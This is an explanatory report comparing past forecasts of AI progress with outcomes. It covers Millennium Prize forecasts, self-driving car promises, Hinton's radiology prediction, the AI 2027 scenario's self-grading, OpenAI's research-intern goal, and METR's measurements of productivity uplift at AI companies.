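The 2059 median came from only 21 people. It appeared beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which Metaculus users then gave a 38% chance. The figures for Tao and for the last days before the proof come from *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). The July figure comes from *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. He thinks users' real expectation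 in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

*An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* quotes the founders of Harmonic, who build AI for mathematics and came closest. They also guessed that their own system might win gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2024, a year before any AI did. So they were slightly too optimistic about their own system and slightly too cautious about the field, as one would expect if the planning fallacy applies mainly to people's own tasks. However, this evidence comes from only one conversation.

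In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel had considered the broader question of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) report gives the experts' median probability as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

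Some of the experts were less surprised by the mathematics than these numbers suggest. Many who gave low chances pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought almost ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had a median forecast of December 2035, also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

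The Riemann hypothesis is also a selected case. Commentators checked the old forecasts because somebody had found a proof. In November 2025, Metaculus users predicted that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved in 2072. It is still open, so nobody knows whether that date is too early or too late. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the probability on prediction markets of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. He thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

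### Why forecasters were too slow

Many forecasters did not extrapolate from recent trends. Of the AI Digest respondents who underestimated Cybench, some cited only the benchmark's difficulty, without considering how fast scores had been rising. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The LEAP experts also seem to have expected the time horizon's growth to slow after 2026, but it is too soon to tell whether they were wrong.

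Some forecasters took an outside view but used an unhelpful reference class. LEAP panelists who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Kahneman and Tversky told forecasters to consult this kind of record, but it came from people working without capable AI. Panelists who gave high chances mostly ignored it and cited recent progress, or a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was at most a year and a half from solving one of the problems. OpenAI solved one about two months after that period ended.

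Fear of seeming extreme is another plausible cause. A forecaster in 2021 who said AI would solve half of the MATH problems within a year would have sounded reckless, since even the forecast of 52% by 2025 looked bold. Reporting the median also hides such forecasts. But none of these studies measured how much this fear affected the answers.

Crowds' low forecasts for AI need an explanation specific to AI, such as the unusual speed of its progress, because crowds don't underestimate everything. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. *The knowability of the future* finds that prices are well calibrated overall across about a million market contracts on many subjects.

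### From benchmark scores to AGI

Organisers need questions they can settle within a year or two, so they choose benchmarks, revenues and prizes. Benchmarks also suit AI developers, because a clear score gives them something to train towards. RE-Bench, for example, consists of self-contained problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge programs and many jobs at once. Forecasters can therefore underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate how well AI will do ordinary work.

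Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who have very different timelines. Their disagreement is largely about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so better forecasts of the scores would not settle it.

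The results contradict the claim that people who follow AI closely always overestimate how fast it will progress. The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Experts and the public

Experts expect more benefit from AI than the public does, as well as faster progress. LEAP's eighth survey asked all three groups about AI's effects in the United States over the next 20 years:

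| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The groups also disagreed about whether AI would make people better at making difficult decisions. Of the experts, 58.3% thought it would, compared with 36.9% of the public, and 39% of the public thought it would make people worse.

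The gap could reflect pro-innovation bias among people who work with AI, since many of them chose the field because they believed in it. But the superforecasters were the most positive group overall, and the institute recruits them for their accuracy, not for any connection with AI. The experts were also as worried about relationships as the public was, so they don't seem to be enthusiastic about every effect of AI. Alternatively, the public may underrate a technology that many people have used only a little, or may be thinking about their own jobs while the experts think about the whole economy.

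## Dated AI promises and scenarios, checked against results

Survey forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, but people who promised specific products by specific dates have often overestimated it. Self-driving cars and the automation of radiology are the best-known examples. More recent forecasts, such as the AI 2027 scenario and AI companies' own targets, have a mixed record.

### Self-driving cars

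Technology companies and carmakers have announced dates for driverless cars since the early 2010s:

| Promise | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin (2012): self-driving cars for ordinary people | 2017 | Waymo, which began as Google's car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford (2016): driverless cars in large numbers for ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car venture in 2022 |
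| Waymo (2018): enough cars for a million trips a day | 2022 | About 70,000 trips a day in 2026 |
| Tesla's Elon Musk (2019): more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) | 2020 | Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in 2025, with an employee in the car |
| Musk (2025): robotaxis available to about half of the US population | End of 2025 | Service in parts of six metropolitan areas in October 2026 |

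All five forecasts were too early, but the missed dates did not mean that driverless taxis would never work. Driverless taxis have spread quickly since 2024. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and that it now operates in 15 markets.

Waymo's cars also seem safe. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo published these figures itself, but it compared its own records with police data for the same streets.

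Waymo's service is less efficient than its number of rides suggests. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds from the state regulator's data that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

Tesla is much further behind. Its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, less than a hundredth of Waymo's total, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). They mostly drive on slow roads, and in the San Francisco Bay Area they still carry a safety driver. In August, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the fleet in Austin, Tesla's first robotaxi city, finally appeared to be working without supervision.

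Tesla now expects customers' own cars to drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *Tesla amână din nou mașina care se conduce singură* (2026), this falls far short of what Musk has been promising for almost a decade, a car that could drive itself anywhere.

### What the forecasts for cars left out

Rare situations were one limitation that forecasters missed. At 3.77 crashes per million miles, human drivers have a crash with injuries about once every 265,000 miles, so a prototype can drive for months without trouble and still be more dangerous than a person. If a car is exactly as safe as those drivers, the chance that it has no such crash is:

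chance of no injury crash in m million miles = e^(−3.77 × m)

The chance that a car only as safe as a human driver would cause no injuries falls to 5% at about 800,000 miles, so a company would need to drive roughly that far without an injury to be reasonably sure that its car was safer. Deaths are much rarer, at about one per 80 million miles in the United States, so the same test for deaths would take about 240 million miles without one.

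Waymo is still finding situations its cars handle badly. Three of its cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market.

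Regulation also matters. According to *Tesla*, an article in the Austrian magazine trend, US rules require cars to have a brake pedal, though a manufacturer can apply for permission to put up to 2,500 cars without one on the road. Tesla didn't seek this permission for its Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, and instead certified the car as compliant itself. The US road safety agency disputes this, but the cars already carry the public in Austin and Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

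Liability is another obstacle that better software alone doesn't remove. A person who supervises the car is responsible for what it does, but once nobody supervises it, much of that responsibility is likely to pass to the company. This gives the company a reason to start with easy roads that it can monitor.

Musk's forecasts, like Seagate's dates for heat-assisted drives, fit the narrow definition of the planning fallacy well. But Tesla also had a commercial interest in early dates, since it sold customers a "Full Self-Driving" package years before the cars could drive themselves. It has since told some of those buyers that their cars' computers can't support unsupervised driving.

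### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Both periods have passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025.

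Radiologists do use AI, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Hinton was partly right about what AI could do with images, but wrong to infer that radiologists would soon be unnecessary.

The main limitation he missed was that the test covered only part of the job. Radiologists in Vancouver spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images, according to one study. They also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures. If AI makes reading a scan cheaper, doctors may also order more scans, the effect Quiggin described for computing in general. Liability slows adoption too, because a hospital needs someone to be responsible for a missed tumour.

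Hinton's error looks more like pro-innovation bias than the planning fallacy, because he went straight from a tool's performance to the claim that it would replace a profession. The planning fallacy explains little of the error, since he was not predicting his own task. Hinton later told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists take about a decade to train, so the present shortage would be worse if medical schools had taken his advice.

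### A five-year forecast from 2021

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, first became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that he had got nearly everything right up to that point.

The article lists three errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. He therefore dated two events too late, by about two years or more, and overestimated one social effect.

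This is an impressive record, but the grader was not independent. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had helped write AI 2027. He also didn't count the predictions or say how many were easy. Kokotajlo's forecast attracted attention because it had turned out well, and other forecasts from 2021 did not get the same scrutiny.

### How the authors of AI 2027 grade it

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In it, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

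The authors included many figures so that they could later check the story. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated a "pace of progress" for each one, which works roughly like this:

pace of progress = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it actually took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the story, leading companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure progress was about a third as fast as predicted.

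AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 its authors thought the lead was at most two months.

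Overall, they judged in February 2026 that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 directly would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%, so they chose the method that made their scenario look worse.

The figure for coding time horizons also depends on which version of an AI Futures Project graph is used for comparison. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

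The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in practice. The objection is a good one because the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the forecasters themselves estimated that this speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted. A reply to the article pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but not that it can run a research programme.

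The authors also used the pace to produce new dates:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace

The scenario's rapid advance begins about 21 months after April 2025 and ends at about 33 months. If progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly later on. Allowing for this gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

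In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the SWE-bench forecast had done badly. Part of the increase may come from that change. Their biggest error was expecting public concern to grow much more than it did. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

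Critics dispute whether these measures reflect real work well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario's task lengths are more than a hundred times longer than OpenAI's internal data support.

### Their changing dates for AGI

The people who wrote AI 2027 were not confident of AGI in 2027, although many people took it to mean they were. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought AGI was as likely as not. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

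| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both medians were later than 2027 when the scenario appeared, because 2027 was closer to the authors' most likely year. The two can be far apart. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster put the median in mid-2031, as Lifland did, and gave the wait a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1. Then:

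most likely wait = median wait × e^(−sigma²) = 6.25 years × 0.37 ≈ 2.3 years

The most likely date is therefore in the summer of 2027, but this forecaster thinks there is only a 16% chance that AGI will arrive by then. Writing a scenario one step at a time also tends to produce an early date. If every step is the most likely next event, the scenario leaves out the delays that will probably occur somewhere along the way. The planner who added up ten medians left out delays in the same way.

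Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and so reported a larger delay than the authors had announced. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* treated 2027 as a failed prediction before the year had begun. Less dramatic forecasts got less attention. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, but the scenario's title gave only the boldest date.

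Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their new median dates for an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They had two main reasons. The first was that measured time horizons for coding seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. The second was a judgment by Kokotajlo, who was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and decided that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks of one year, not three. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months.

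The August update changed the dates only slightly. In November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. Lifland's median for this milestone had previously been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's post *Quickly, There's No Time*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

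Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. They took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Even under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was less than 4%. Either something unlikely had happened or the model was overconfident, and they began looking for mistakes in it.

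Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress this year. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies also set dates for themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that it might "totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). The Information described the same dates as a specific prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Goals and predictions differ because a company may reasonably announce a goal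 that it has only a 40% chance of reaching.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building a research intern. It defined a research intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

When OpenAI set the October goal, its definition was looser and allowed several interpretations, though OpenAI doesn't seem to have lowered the standard much after March 2026. That month Hvylya, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, described the planned system as able to handle small research problems by itself, which sounds more demanding than working "under human direction". But in the interview itself, Pachocki talked about delegating tasks that would take a person a few days, which is close to the final definition.

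Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The published evidence is also weaker than the announcement. OpenAI reported that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days. A human intern needs help too, so this doesn't show that OpenAI missed its goal, but an outside grader could have decided that it met the goal or that it didn't.

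If OpenAI did reach the goal, it finished an ambitious project of its own on time, which counts against the planning fallacy. But a company that defines its own goal can decide what counts as finished when the deadline arrives. In Buehler's studies, by contrast, teachers decided what counted as finished, and students met their deadlines more often than they met their own predicted completion dates.

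OpenAI will find it harder to declare the 2028 goal met without good evidence. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A clear test, agreed before March 2028 and graded by someone outside the company, would make the result much more informative.

In 2025, Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make the prediction precise enough to score and gave it about a 6% chance. He underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026, so his doubts about Anthropic's date may also have been too strong.

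### Whether changing a forecast shows bias

When a forecaster keeps changing a predicted date, the direction of the changes helps show whether they are biased or learning. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance today but expects to say 30% next month should say 30% now. Sound revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly or started from a biased estimate.

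A median date that keeps moving later doesn't necessarily show bias. Suppose an event has a 13% chance of happening each year, however long people have waited. The median wait is always about five years, so an unbiased forecaster would make the median date a year later every year until the event happened. Someone who always puts AGI five years away could therefore be unbiased.

Musk does not have that excuse, because his dates were usually only a year or two away. If eight independent one-year forecasts each have an even chance of being right, the chance that all eight are wrong is 1 in 256, and Musk sounded much more confident than even odds.

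The passage of time explains only part of the 2025 revisions. Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, while only nine months passed. But in 2026, new evidence of faster progress led him and Lifland to choose earlier dates. Nobody could have predicted the whole sequence from the first change, so it looks more like updating than a habit of postponing. Both published their old dates and their reasons, which makes the record easy to check.

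Lifland's median forecast had earlier moved from 2060 to 2031 in about four years, in five steps that each brought the date closer. He recalls that in 2021 he assumed people interested in AI were biased towards short timelines, and corrected for it. The next year he concluded that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Correcting for other people's optimism probably made his own forecast worse, although this will remain uncertain until AGI arrives or the forecast dates pass.

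Commercial interest is a weak explanation for the early dates in AI 2027. Its authors have no product to sell, and they want governments and companies to slow AI down. They may still give early dates too much weight because they spend their time with people who expect AGI soon. Lifland gives this as a possible reason for one of his changes in 2024. Such company could also make them overreact to a striking report.

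Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite criticism. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that many people who revised their dates in November should have done so months earlier, when AI companies were already describing the speedup. He also worries that some are now overcorrecting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The November forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. The forecasters assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI development by much, but they are also campaigning for such a slowdown. If it happens, a later arrival won't show whether their date was too early.

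## Measured gains from AI tools compared with expected gains

The forecasters who chose earlier dates in November 2026 relied heavily on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at one company. Researchers call this speedup "uplift", the factor by which AI tools multiply the pace of a person or organisation. People who use the tools usually report large uplifts, but few studies have compared those reports with measurements.

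### The 2025 trial

An early experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), encouraged high expectations. Programmers wrote the same small web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took 56% less time than those without it. But the task was to write a new program, while professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing ones.

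For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers with moderate experience of AI tools, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers chose 246 tasks from these projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

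| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on completion time | Time for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers lost time by using AI but still thought they had saved nearly as much time as they had expected to. One possible reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who finishes a repair in two hours with AI can't know how long it would have taken without it.

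In Buehler's tutorial experiment, observers were more cautious than the people doing the work, but here the outside experts expected even larger savings than the programmers did. The experts had no tasks of their own to finish, so their error looks more like pro-innovation bias than the planning fallacy in its narrow sense.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects very well, so they may often have known what to change before an AI tool could help. The trial is good evidence that experienced people can misjudge how a tool affects their work, but it provides little evidence about programmers in general.

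### Why the repeat trial failed

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero.

By February 2026, METR had decided that these figures were unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case the researchers made them do the work without AI. One participant avoided any job that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

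A trial can miss a real gain if programmers leave out the tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for three of them without affecting the rest. AI then saves 15 of the 100 hours. If the programmer withholds those three jobs from the trial, it will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Another programmer completed none of the tasks he or she had to do without AI.

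METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, based on these problems and on conversations with participants. This conclusion depends on programmers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with, and in the first trial they were wrong about its average effect. But someone who expects a job to take ten times longer without AI could be badly wrong about how much time AI saves and still be right that it saves some.

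### What people say about their own gains

In a survey about AI at work published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a programmer may build a chart of server activity ten times faster than before, but the chart may not be worth much.

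Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR suggests was because they remembered the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains. Their caution may have made their estimates more accurate, but it could also have made the estimates too low. Lifland similarly underestimated AI progress when he allowed for other people's optimism.

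Anthropic has also used a staff survey as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### Anthropic's staff and Anthropic's models

From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 staff members. They published their conclusions on 5 November.

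According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

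METR's other main figure comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that the rate had about doubled, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The staff's 12 and the index's 1.9 could both be right, because speeding up part of a process leaves the rest unchanged:

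overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on the work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), or about 1.85, times as fast. Even if the staff work took no time at all, the process would be only twice as fast.

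The baselines also differ. Staff compared their productivity with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff already had AI tools. The agreement in the example is therefore partly luck, and it doesn't show that staff were 12 times as productive.

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026). In a common economic formula, for example, if coding contributes a third of the value of research and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. This assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when AI can write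 long programs with almost no effort. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own and noted that some colleagues disagreed.

### How far the Anthropic estimate can be trusted

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It acknowledged that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress in the baseline period may also have been unusually slow. But the index could understate the eventual effect if AI takes over more kinds of research.

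The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Imas and Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's.

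Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

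Anthropic had a reason to appear to be progressing quickly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration in AI development. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Neither fact fits the idea that everyone close to AI exaggerates its effects.

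### Benchmark tasks and tasks inside the companies

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that on METR's benchmark, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, had the same success rate on tasks that take people 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show its limits.

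The tasks also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences that METR itself lists: a computer can score every answer, the AI system doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have lasting consequences.

In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often AI agents complete the tasks its researchers actually give them. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%) or writing the software that runs finished models (25%).

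Naam calculated from internal results that agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons inferred from the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment favours AI, so it weakens his case instead of manufacturing the gap. OpenAI's published success rates also give a rough check. Suppose the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, and take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of OpenAI's two ranges. The time horizons are then:

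| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's, even without his adjustment. The figure is extrapolated a long way from tasks of two hours or more, so the close match is partly luck, but it supports the rough size of his estimate.

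The check also shows that Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose. He argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, and the slow improvement of OpenAI's agents at 80% success supports him. At 50% success, they improved almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend, which doubles about every four months. The higher rate matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but someone who can check the answer in a minute may be happy with an agent that fails half the time.

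Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times skilled programmers who may be new to the problem, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. A job that counts as ten hours on the benchmark might therefore take one hour inside OpenAI. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's ratios to about 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google. However, ten is the top of the estimated range, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

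OpenAI's measurements also have weaknesses. Its September report said that an AI system classified the outcomes, uncertain cases were excluded, and task lengths were estimates. The company also warned that some of the later improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). An agent's success rate will rise if researchers learn to avoid its weak points and fall if they trust it with harder work.

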